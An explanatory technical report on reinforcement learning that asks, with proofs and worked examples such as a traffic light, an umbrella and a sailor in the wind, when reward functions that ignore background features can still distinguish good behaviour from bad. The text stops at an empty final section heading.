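# Can reward functions that ignore background features still distinguish behaviours?

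## What are background features, invariant rewards and distinct behaviours?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. People write the reward function by hand or fit it to data, and it rarely accounts for everything around the agent. A reward for a robot that opens boxes usually ignores the colour of the wall behind the box, and a reward for written answers may ignore their length. These omissions keep accidental signals out of training, but an omitted feature may be the only difference between behaviour the designer wants and behaviour the designer doesn't want. Determining exactly when that happens requires a little mathematics, nearly all of it standard.

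### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. A policy π formally represents a behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state.

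The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives after t steps has weight γᵗ. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it collects.

There is a second way to compute the return, and most of the later arguments rest on it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with each visit discounted by *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025)'s criterion of how far in the future it lies:

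dπ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up over all states and actions, gives the return:

J(π) = Σ dπ(s, a) R(s, a)

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this splits the calculation into one step that does not involve the reward and another that is linear in it.

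A robot might get a reward of 1 for every step that begins with a plate in the rack, with γ = 0.9. If it racks the plate in its first move, at step 0, the plate is there from step 1 onwards, so the total occupancy of "plate in rack" is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The return is also 9. If the robot idles for one step first, both numbers fall to 8.1. Some works, including *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023), scale the occupancy measure so that its entries sum to one. The return is then the reward-weighted sum of the entries multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

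Two different policies can produce the same behaviour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses two policies that agree in the starting state but choose different actions in a state that neither ever reaches. Their occupancy measures are identical, so every reward function gives them equal returns. We therefore use "distinct behaviours" to mean policies with different occupancy measures.

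### Retained features and background

Now write each state as a pair, s = (x, b). The retained features x are the parts of the state on which the reward may still depend. The background b is whatever the designer wants the reward to ignore. A reward is invariant to the background when

R((x, b), a) = R((x, b′), a) for every x, a, b and b′,

or, equivalently, when some function r satisfies R((x, b), a) = r(x, a). The return then depends on a policy only through how often it meets each combination of x and a.

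A driving examiner's marking sheet is close to an invariant reward. It covers speed, lane position and signalling, so the same manoeuvre earns the same marks whether the street is lined with shops or trees. But if the sheet doesn't cover pedestrians, a candidate who drives through a puddle and soaks people waiting for a bus gets the same marks as one who drives through it beside an empty pavement.

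Roboticists want the same portability. A task such as opening a box rarely looks the same twice, and in *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that reward models trained on images tend to memorise the pixels in their training data. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target through a video, expresses the tracks in coordinates centred on the object, and computes the reward from the tracks alone. The relative motions correspond to x, and the lighting, wall and camera angle are part of b. They obtained a reward from as few as five demonstrations and could reuse it on a real robot, without retraining, after moving the object, moving the camera or swapping the object for another. Invariance also has a statistical benefit, because a learning algorithm needs more data to work out which actions helped when the reward fluctuates with events outside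 the agent's control.

Xu and colleagues also use "invariance" in another sense. Potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of a state function to the reward, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they call this optimality invariance. It concerns changes to the reward function, whereas invariance to the background concerns changes to the state under a fixed reward function.

Skalse and Abate note that a reward that also depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over next states without changing any return. However, this averaging can make the reward depend on the background. Suppose a boat earns 1 for reaching the harbour. This reward does not depend on the wind, but its average over next states is the probability of reaching the harbour, which does. Invariance is therefore a property of the reward as the designer wrote it, before any averaging.

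A reward can ignore a feature and still carry information about it. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) assumes that the task-relevant part of the state fully determines the reward, and that the rest of the state shares no information with the reward. A reward for driving slowly can meet the first condition but fail the second. It doesn't depend directly on rain, but if drivers slow down in the rain, the rewards reveal something about the weather.

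### Control-relevant is not the same as reward-relevant

Whether an agent can influence a feature and whether the true reward depends on that feature are separate questions, but papers sometimes use one assumption to settle both. For instance, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) defines a setting in which exogenous features, those that the agent's actions do not affect, also have no influence on the reward. This simplification is legitimate for proving results about an algorithm. It is risky as a habit of thought, because it can lead people to assume that the reward can leave out a feature just because the agent cannot change it.

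*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the questions with the example of someone opening a curtain to let in sunlight. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) does the same with the example of driving a car. The table uses both examples, along with a traffic light that Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere.

| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
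|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The curtain; the car's speed and position | A bird that the moving curtain scares away; the music in the car |
| **Exogenous** | The weather outside the window; a traffic light | A plane in the distance; remote scenery |

Liu and colleagues also list surrounding vehicles as uncontrollable, because they count a feature as controllable only if the action affects it directly. But they acknowledge that other drivers react when a car cuts in, so under the stricter definition of "exogenous" above, other cars belong in the top row.

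Wind is hard to place in this table. Like the distant plane, it is beyond a sailor's control, and a reward for reaching the harbour does not depend on it directly, but it affects which course gets the sailor there. Suppose the wind blows from the east or the west with equal probability, and each wind leaves only one course that reaches the harbour. A sailor who chooses the course to suit the wind always arrives, while one who always steers the same course arrives half the time. If arrival brings a reward of 1 straight away, their expected returns are 1 and 0.5, so the reward distinguishes the two policies.

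The missing notion is control-relevance. A control-relevant feature is one that the agent can change, or one that affects how such features change. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, make this precise by dividing the state into a controllable part y, an uncontrollable part w that affects y, and an uncontrollable part e that does not. The probability of the next state then factors as

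p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e)

In the sailor example, y is the boat's position, w is the wind and e is the plane overhead. The formula does not include the reward, so it does not determine which of these parts are relevant to the reward.

Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues call a feature reward-relevant if it influences any present or future reward, even through other features, so the wind is reward-relevant by their definition. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses "control-relevant" for features that determine the reward and hence the best action, which this report calls reward-relevant features.

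Such differences explain part of an apparent dispute. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang and colleagues conclude that the best plan depends only on information that is both controllable and reward-relevant, provided that the discarded exogenous features do not affect the controllable ones and that their effect on the reward is a separate, additive term. Liu and colleagues reject this conclusion, holding that an agent needs everything that influences the reward, controllable or not. Wind violates the first condition, and a traffic light violates the second because the value of crossing a junction depends on the light's colour. A reward that ignores the light is the same for crossing on red as for crossing on green. Wang and colleagues themselves say that an agent should not ignore information of either kind. Their conclusion holds under their conditions, but Liu and colleagues are right that many environments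 do not meet them.

### Reward, representation and policy

Designers can make the reward, the representation or the policy invariant, and the consequences differ. An invariant reward satisfies the equation given earlier. A representation is a function φ, usually a neural network, that turns the state into a shorter list of numbers for other components to use. It is invariant when φ(x, b) = φ(x, b′). An invariant policy gives each action the same probability in (x, b) as in (x, b′).

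Anything computed only from an invariant representation, such as a reward or a policy, is also invariant. But an invariant reward can still favour a policy that depends on background features, as it does for the sailor who reads the wind.

It therefore matters which inputs each component uses. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts future video frames in order to plan. It re-encodes each frame into four groups of numbers, which correspond to the four cells of the table, and trains a reward predictor that uses only the two reward-relevant groups. In the paper's tests, most of the effect of changing the background fell on the other two groups. But the planner gets its predicted rewards from a different component, which can use all four groups, so the design doesn't guarantee that the rewards used to choose a plan are invariant.

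Policies can be made to ignore background features more directly. The agents in *Reward as Observation* (2026) receive only rewards and actions as input, so they never see the scene. Swapping the colour palette left their performance nearly unchanged, and a driving policy trained on a two-dimensional racing game worked in a three-dimensional rendering with the same underlying dynamics. This invariance depends on the reward also ignoring the background. If the reward changed with the colours, the policy's behaviour could change too.

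Bastankhah and colleagues study how invariance can arise without being imposed by hand, in agents trained for empowerment. Such an agent chooses a repertoire of skills so that the states it later reaches give as much information as possible about which skill it was using. They prove that at least one optimal repertoire does not depend on the control-irrelevant part e. Other optimal repertoires may still depend on e, so they also assume that policies use as little information about the state as they can. Under this assumption and some further conditions, the learned representation is also invariant to e.

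This is useful for any reward that also ignores e, but not for one that depends on a traffic light. A red light does not physically stop a car, so a light on a fixed timer counts as control-irrelevant. This kind of representation therefore makes a junction on red indistinguishable from the same junction on green, and no reward computed from it can penalise running a red light.

### What it means to tell two behaviours apart

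In the weakest sense, a reward distinguishes two policies, or "separates" them as the term is used here, when it gives them different returns, J(π₁) ≠ J(π₂). Separation doesn't depend on which policy has the higher return, so multiplying a reward by −1 reverses the ranking within each separated pair but leaves the same pairs separated.

A designer normally also wants the intended behaviour to have a higher return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, or an ordering over the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. A reward realises the task if the returns match that specification. Naming only the best policy leaves the ranking of other behaviours open. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, for example, "reach the goal as fast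 as possible" does not specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a practical reason to care about the whole ordering of policies. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward makes that policy optimal, so the problem would be nearly trivial if only a single optimal policy mattered. But training rarely finds the optimum in complex environments, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training does find. Their guarantee that such a reward exists also assumes that the reward can depend on the entire state, so it may not hold when the reward must ignore part of the state.

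Even a reward function that uses every feature cannot express some orderings of behaviours. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions in which a designer accepts every combination of choices except taking the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, then each action must be optimal in each state, so the forbidden combination is optimal too. Invariance to background features does not cause failures like this one.

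Both of these senses take the reward as given. When the reward has to be learned, the problem is whether data can reveal which behaviours the true reward separates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that maps each possible reward to the data it would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same relevant result, such as the same optimal policy.

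If a town's traffic lights are always green, a reward that penalises running a red light and one that ignores the colour fit demonstrations of driving there equally well. It makes no difference in that town which of the two an algorithm learns, but it does in a town with working lights. Skalse and Abate reach a similar general result in their analysis of learning from demonstrations. Under the standard models of how a demonstrator's choices relate to reward, the remaining ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward stays in the environment where the algorithm learned it, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment. Use in new environments is one of the main reasons for wanting an invariant reward.

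## When can no invariant reward tell two behaviours apart?

A policy's return under an invariant reward depends only on how often the policy takes each action at each x. These frequencies are the policy's marginal occupancy. To compute it, add up the entries of the occupancy measure that differ only in the background:

mπ(x, a) = Σ dπ((x, b), a), summed over all values of b

Two policies get equal returns under every invariant reward exactly when their marginal occupancies are equal.

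### Proof of the criterion

The proof is a derivation made here, and it needs only the formula for the return given earlier. Write the reward as r(x, a) and collect the terms that share the same x and a:

J(π) = Σ mπ(x, a) r(x, a)

If two policies have the same marginal occupancy, the right-hand side is the same for both, whatever r is. If their marginal occupancies differ at some pair (x*, a*), the reward that is 1 for taking action a* at x* and 0 for everything else distinguishes them. This reward is invariant because it does not depend on b, and a policy's return under it is mπ(x*, a*), so the two returns differ.

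The criterion also covers policies with memory. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) that the return depends only on the occupancy measure, even when a policy chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far.

The word "every" matters in the criterion because a particular invariant reward may fail to separate two policies even when their marginal occupancies differ. A reward that is always zero, for example, separates nothing. For a given pair of policies, the rewards that produce a tie are the solutions of one linear equation, and a finite number of these equations cannot cover the space of rewards. So for any finite list of policies with different marginal occupancies, some invariant reward separates all of them, and a designer who drew the reward values at random from a continuous range would almost surely find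 one.

For two policies, the designer can also choose which one scores higher, by flipping the sign of the reward if necessary. With three or more, the desired order may be impossible, but this can happen even when the reward uses the whole state, as examples from Abel and colleagues show.

If the reward can also depend on the next retained features x′, the same proof works with the frequencies of the triples (x, a, x′) instead of the pairs (x, a).

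### The traffic light

Suppose a driver meets a traffic light at every step and can go or wait. The light is red or green with probability 1/2 each, independently of its earlier colours. Its colour is the background, and the only part of the situation that changes. Driver A goes only on green, driver B goes only on red, and driver C tosses a coin without looking at the light. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the driver goes on green or waits on red. The designer's reward, however, does not depend on the light's colour.

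Averages per step are easier to read here than discounted sums. For such averages, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines the occupancy measure as the long-run share of steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a. The same criterion and proof apply. The table shows these shares, calculated for this report.

| Driver | Go on green | Wait on green | Go on red | Wait on red | Go, either colour | True reward per step |
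|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reward that ignores the light must assign a single number u to going and a single number v to waiting. All three drivers go half the time, so they all receive an average reward of (u + v)/2 per step. Whatever values the designer chooses for u and v, the most careful driver scores the same as the one who crosses only on red.

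If the light is green with probability 0.8, A goes on 80% of steps and B on 20%. A reward of 1 for going gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so it separates them, but only because A goes more often. A driver D who ignores the light and goes at random on 80% of steps has the same marginal occupancy as A, so no invariant reward separates D from A. Yet D obeys the light on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of steps, while A always obeys it.

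Worse, under the reward that puts A above B, a driver who never stops earns 1 and beats them both. In general, a driver who goes in a fraction p of steps earns pu + (1 − p)v. This is linear in p, so the best policy is either always to go or never to go, unless u = v, when all drivers tie. No invariant reward therefore makes A the only best driver.

These results depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the car has a driver-assistance system that reads the signal, and the agent's two actions are "obey the signal" and "defy the signal". A always obeys, B always defies, and C does each half the time. A reward of 1 for "obey" then separates all three drivers. It also satisfies the definition of invariance because it depends only on the action, even though what the car does to obey depends on the light.

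A retained feature can provide the same information as an ignored one. Suppose x records whether the cross traffic is moving. If it moves exactly when the driver's light is red, the designer can reward going while the cross traffic stands still, which separates A from B without referring to the light. A retained feature helps less if it is unreliable. Suppose red and green are equally likely again, and the cross traffic matches the light only 90% of the time. A then goes on 90% of the steps when the cross traffic stands still and on 10% of the steps when it moves. A driver who watches only the cross traffic and goes at random with these frequencies has the same marginal occupancy as A, but obeys the light on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of steps.

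### Every policy has a background-blind imitator

Driver D matches driver A's marginal occupancy without looking at the light. Such a match exists for every policy whenever the background does not affect how the retained features change:

P(x′ | x, b, a) = P(x′ | x, a)

Under this assumption, take any policy π and define a new policy π̃ by

π̃(a | x) = mπ(x, a) / mπ(x)

where mπ(x) is the sum of mπ(x, a) over all actions. At each x, the new policy takes each action with the frequency that π has at x when averaged over backgrounds. If π never reaches x, any choice of actions there will do. The new policy never uses b, and it has the same marginal occupancy as π. It is the background-blind imitator of π.

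The proof, adapted here from a standard argument, rests on the flow equations. These keep account of how a policy comes to be at each x′:

mπ(x′) = μ(x′) + γ Σ mπ(x, a) P(x′ | x, a)

Here μ(x′) is the probability that the retained features start at x′. Every later visit to x′ comes one step after some x and some action, which explains the sum and the factor γ. Without the assumption, the transition probability would depend on the background b, so the sum would need the full occupancy measure.

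The definition of π̃ gives mπ(x, a) = mπ(x) π̃(a | x). Substituting this into the flow equations gives a system of linear equations for the frequencies mπ(x), and the only policy that appears in it is π̃. The imitator's frequencies satisfy the same system.

The system has only one solution. For any two solutions, consider the sum of the absolute values of the entries in their difference. Applying the transition probabilities to the difference cannot increase this sum, so the equations imply that the sum is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the sum must be zero. The two policies therefore visit each x equally often, and multiplying by π̃(a | x) shows that their marginal occupancies are equal.

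An invariant reward therefore cannot strictly favour responding to the background. A policy that reads b earns the same return as its imitator, which does not, so background-blind policies can achieve the best return available to any policy. An invariant reward does not rule out responding to the background either. Because the two policies tie, something other than the reward, such as the starting point of training, must determine which one is learned.

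### Where the construction comes from

Laroche and colleagues use the ratio that defines the imitator to replace a policy with memory by one that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure. They knew this result for finite, discounted problems from unpublished lecture notes and thought that nobody had formally proved it. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof for countable state spaces and notes that it extends to much more general ones. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a textbook theorem by Puterman for the closely related mapping between occupancy measures and policies without memory. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* uses the same ratio to solve a decision problem. It finds the occupancy measure with the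 highest return, then divides by the state frequencies to recover a policy.

An older construction similar to the imitator averages over irrelevant information one step at a time. Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn (2015), in *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes*, call this the "Principle of Irrelevant Information". They take a random choice that depends on a relevant variable and an irrelevant one, and average its distribution over the irrelevant variable, given the relevant one. The new choice has the same joint distribution with the relevant variable as the original, so any cost that depends only on the choice and the relevant variable keeps its expected value. They then apply the principle backwards through a multi-step problem. Bastankhah and colleagues also average actions over the background in the proof of their theorem on noise-invariant skills.

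Averaging step by step gives a slightly different imitator, whose behaviour may change over time. At step t, it takes each action with the probability that π takes it at step t, given the current x. At every step, it combines x and a as often as π does, so the same imitator works for every discount factor. The simpler imitator above has fixed action probabilities, but these can depend on γ.

The assumption behind the construction restricts only the effect of b on x, so x and the agent's actions may affect b in any way. For example, the driver who soaks people at a bus stop changes the background, but the assumption still holds because wet pedestrians do not slow the car down. The background also does not have to start out independent of the retained features.

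*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* makes the stronger assumption that the background evolves on its own and starts out independent of the controllable part. Its algorithm relies on the occupancy measure splitting into a controllable factor and a background factor, which, according to the paper, generally happens only for policies that ignore the background.

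A two-bit example in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) shows how the split fails. The agent controls one bit, which starts at 1. Action 1 switches it to 0, and action 0 leaves it alone. The other bit is background and never changes. Suppose the background bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent always copies it as its first action. After one step the two bits are always opposite, so they are no longer independent. If the agent chose its first action by a coin toss instead, all four combinations would be equally likely. In both cases the controlled bit is 1 half the time, and that is all an invariant reward can depend on after the first step. The same paper proves that policies that ignore the background can reach any controllable state at a given step with the same maximum probability as policies that can also use the background. The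 imitator that changes over time extends this result from the maximum to every achievable probability.

### What the imitator does not copy

Two policies can have the same occupancy measure and still produce different sequences of events. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. Their example policy continues a fixed number of times and then stops. If it continues twice and γ = 0.9, the discounted frequency is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for continuing and 0.9² = 0.81 for stopping. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 0.81/2.71, or about 0.3, at every step, so it may stop at once or run for a long time, whereas the original policy always stops at the third step.

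A reward with memory might succeed where ordinary invariant rewards fail. Suppose the traffic light strictly alternates between red and green and is equally likely to start on either. Driver A now goes on every other step. A reward that depends on the driver's previous action could be higher when the driver alternates, which would distinguish A from the coin-tosser C.

But the reward would not separate A from a driver who ignores the light, picks the first action at random and then alternates. Both produce the same sequences of actions with the same probabilities. The driver who ignores the light happens to be in step with it half the time and obeys it perfectly, and otherwise crosses on every red and stops at every green. Driver B also produces the same sequences, so the reward cannot separate A from B either.

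The general argument, also derived here, again assumes that the background does not affect how x changes. Suppose the imitator remembers all the retained features and actions so far, and chooses each action with the probability that π would choose it given that record. It then produces every sequence of retained features and actions with the same probability as π. So even a reward computed from the whole retained history cannot strictly favour responding to the background.

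In practice the background may have a small effect on the retained features. Suppose that, for each x and a, the distribution of x′ under any background stays within ε of a single reference distribution, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. For rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of a policy and its imitator then differ by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

This follows from substituting the reference distribution into the flow equations of both policies. The substitution leaves a total error of at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in each set of equations, and solving them magnifies the combined error by at most 1/(1 − γ). The marginal occupancies therefore differ by a total of at most 4γε/(1 − γ)². Because the positive and negative differences sum to zero, a reward between 0 and 1 can produce a difference in return of at most half this total, or 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001,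 this bound is 0.18, while returns can be as high as 10. The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1 because small effects have more time to build up.

In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar bound for a different kind of omitted information. Their agent cannot see the state directly, so it relies on past observations and actions. They keep only a window of the l most recent actions and the observations around them. They assume that each new action and observation shrinks any disagreement between two beliefs about the current state to at most a fraction 1 − κ of its previous size. Every policy that uses the full history then has a counterpart that uses only the window, and whose reward and safety cost each differ from the original's by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)². The proof uses an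 artificial model in which rewards, costs and transitions depend only on the window. In that model, the occupancy ratio gives a window policy that matches the full-history policy exactly.

### Damage makes the light matter

The assumption fails badly if crossing on red has consequences that still affect the reward. Suppose crossing on red always damages the car, and let x record whether the previous step caused damage. The reward is 1 for each crossing, minus 5 each time x records damage. This reward is still invariant because it does not depend directly on the light. The table gives the results, also calculated for this report, when the light is equally likely to be red or green.

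| Driver | Crossings per step | Damage per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: goes on green only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: goes on red only | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| C: tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Always goes | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Never goes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C still cross equally often, but they now damage the car at different rates, so their marginal occupancies differ. A reward can distinguish behaviours whose marginal occupancies over the retained features differ, even if it ignores the feature that explains the difference. The wind worked the same way in the earlier sailor example.

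Driver A also earns more than every driver who ignores the light. A driver who ignores the light and goes on a share p of steps earns p − 2.5p = −1.5p, so the most they can earn is 0, by never going. This strict preference for responding to the background was impossible while the background had no effect on x.

The change also separates A from D, which tied when the light was green 80% of the time. A now earns 0.8 per step. D crosses on 80% of steps and damages the car on 16% of all steps (0.8 × 0.2), so it earns 0.8 − 5 × 0.16 = 0 per step.

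The trace has to show up in a feature that the reward retains. If crossing on red damages only other people's cars, and x records only damage to the driver's own car, A, B and C tie again under an even light. The same is true if crossing on red causes only near misses, because they leave no dent.

When damage is rarer, the reward differs less between behaviours. Suppose that crossing on red causes damage only 10% of the time. With an even light, A earns 0.5 per step, C earns 0.375 and B earns 0.25, so the reward still separates them and ranks them in the right order. But a driver who always goes earns 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, more than all three. Each crossing on red earns 1 and loses only 0.5 on average to the damage penalty, so the best policy under this reward is to run every red light. Stopping at red would be worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded 10.

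## Which background terms can be removed without changing how behaviours are ranked?

If a reward includes a term that depends only on the background, such as a bonus for every sunny day, subtracting that term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as the agent cannot influence the weather. However, making the rest of the reward ignore the background can make good and bad behaviour tie, as it did for the drivers at the traffic light.

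### Subtracting what the agent cannot influence

Consider an agent that adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network, with a reward of minus the percentage of users who have too little bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many customers are online, so the reward swings up and down for reasons unrelated to the settings. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) took up this problem in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. With b for the exogenous part of the state and x for the rest, they assume that the transition probabilities factor as

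P(x′, b′ | x, b, a) = P(b′ | b) · P(x′ | x, b, a)

The background may affect x, but neither x nor the agent's actions affect the background. They also write the reward as a sum:

R(x, b, a) = f(b) + g(x, b, a)

Let V(x, b; h) be the highest expected return available from a state with h steps left. Their first theorem splits it in two:

V(x, b; h) = F(b; h) + G(x, b; h)

F is the expected discounted sum of f over the remaining steps, and G is the highest return available from g alone.

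The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent maximises f(b) + g(x, b, a) over its actions. The term f(b) is the same for every action, so it comes outside the maximum. With more steps left, the agent also counts the value of the next state, which splits into F and G by the induction hypothesis. The action has no effect on b′, so the expected value of F is the same for every action and also comes outside. The terms left inside the maximum are those of the same decision problem with g as its reward.

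It follows that any policy that is optimal for g is optimal for the full reward. Dietterich and colleagues' lemma covers only optimal policies, but the whole ranking survives for the same reason. For any policy π,

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[f(bₜ)] + Jg(π)

where Jg(π) is the return computed from g. The first sum does not depend on π, so subtracting f shifts every return by the same amount.

The additive form of the reward is a weak assumption. Because g may depend on b, a designer can pick any function f, subtract it from the reward and call the remainder g. The more substantive assumption is that the transition factors. A poor estimate of f may slow learning, but it cannot change the ranking as long as the estimate's inputs are exogenous.

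### When the subtraction speeds up learning

To estimate a policy's return, a learner can run the policy many times and average the results. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the return. Write B_f and B_g for the discounted sums of f and g in a single run. The variance of their total is

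Var(B_f) + Var(B_g) + 2 Cov(B_f, B_g)

Subtracting f leaves only Var(B_g), which is an improvement exactly when

Var(B_f) > −2 Cov(B_f, B_g)

If B_f has variance 100, B_g has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, subtracting f cuts the required number of runs by a factor of 101. But suppose that B_g is 1 or −1 with equal probability and B_f always equals −B_g. The total is then always zero, so a single run is enough to measure it. Subtracting f would add noise in this case, because B_f would no longer cancel the variation in B_g.

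Dietterich and colleagues tested the idea on a simulator of the phone network, which they built from five days of hourly data from 105 cells. The agent chose the signal threshold at which a user could switch to another frequency band. After an initial period of data collection, their method searched for exogenous combinations of the state variables, used them to fit a linear prediction of the reward, and trained the agent on the part of the reward that this prediction did not explain. Agents trained this way converged in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had achieved 73% as much improvement over the manufacturer's settings, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

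They also built a small artificial problem that violates the condition. The variance of the exogenous return was 0.235, below the required 0.388. As the theory predicts, an agent that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward. To the researchers' surprise, two agents that estimated the split from data did as well as the full-reward agent. The estimation methods had removed additional exogenous variation that nobody had noticed when designing the problem, and this weakened the negative correlation.

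### The remaining reward may still depend on the background

The remainder g(x, b, a) takes b as an input, and every agent in these experiments observed the complete state. Only the training signal changed. An agent on the phone network could still learn different thresholds for busy and quiet hours.

*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) and *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) both describe the 2018 method as filtering out the exogenous process, and warn that policies that ignore exogenous states can be suboptimal. That is true of such policies, but the agents in the 2018 work could respond to everything they observed.

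It does apply to designs that drop b altogether, unless they make further assumptions. An appendix to *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the absence of any exogenous effect on the reward "reward sparsity" and treats it as an additional restriction on the 2018 model. In the setting of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, b affects neither the reward nor x, so discarding it loses nothing and makes learning much more efficient. If an agent can control 3 out of 100 two-valued features, the full state has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, but the controllable part has only 8. Without being given the controllable features in advance, the paper's algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from a number of trial runs that grows polynomially with the size of the controllable part and with the logarithm of the number of features.

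### Four parts of a reward

To see what a designer loses by making g ignore the background, suppose for now that the reward depends only on the background and the action. Any such reward is the sum of four parts:

R(b, a) = μ + β(b) + α(a) + ι(b, a)

Here μ is the average reward over all backgrounds and actions, with backgrounds weighted by their probabilities and actions weighted equally. The background term β(b) is the average reward in background b, minus μ. The action term α(a) is the average reward for action a, minus μ. The interaction ι(b, a) is what remains of the reward after subtracting μ, β(b) and α(a). Statisticians use the same decomposition in the analysis of variance.

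Deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella is an example with all four parts. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the rewards are those in the table. The table also decomposes the true reward for the traffic light when red and green are equally likely.

| Situation | Reward | Constant | Background | Action | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | +0.5 | +1 |
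| Rain, no umbrella | −6 | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dry, umbrella | −1 | −2.5 | +2 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Dry, no umbrella | 0 | −2.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Green, go | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Green, wait | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Red, go | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Red, wait | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The weather causes the largest swings in the umbrella reward, and the designer can subtract its term without changing the ranking because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. (A term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way when people compare two answers to one prompt.) The best policy is still to carry the umbrella only when it rains, which averages −1.5 on the original scale. If the designer also removes the interaction between weather and action, only the action term distinguishes the two choices, and it favours carrying the umbrella every day, which averages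 −2 on the original scale.

When red and green are equally likely, the traffic-light reward is a constant plus an interaction, with no background term or action term. Averaging over the colour of the light therefore gives both going and waiting a reward of 0.5. When the light is green 80% of the time, the reward also has an action term, because going averages 0.8 and waiting averages 0.2. The averaged reward then again favours never stopping.

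The weights used in the averages affect the sizes of the parts but not whether there is an interaction, provided every background and action has some weight. The interaction is zero exactly when switching from one action to another changes the reward by the same amount in every background. Carrying an umbrella raises the reward by 3 in the rain and lowers it by 1 when it is dry, so this reward has an interaction.

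When the reward also depends on retained features x, the same decomposition works with the pair (x, a) in place of the action a. An invariant reward can then express the constant and the term that depends on (x, a).

Dropping the interaction can be harmless if no available policy can exploit it. If at every step the background is statistically independent of x and the action, and has the distribution used in the averages, the interaction averages to zero whatever the agent does. So the averaged umbrella reward correctly ranks always carrying an umbrella (−2) above never carrying one (−3). It goes wrong only when the comparison includes people who look out of the window before deciding whether to carry one.

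### Ordering stock before and after seeing demand

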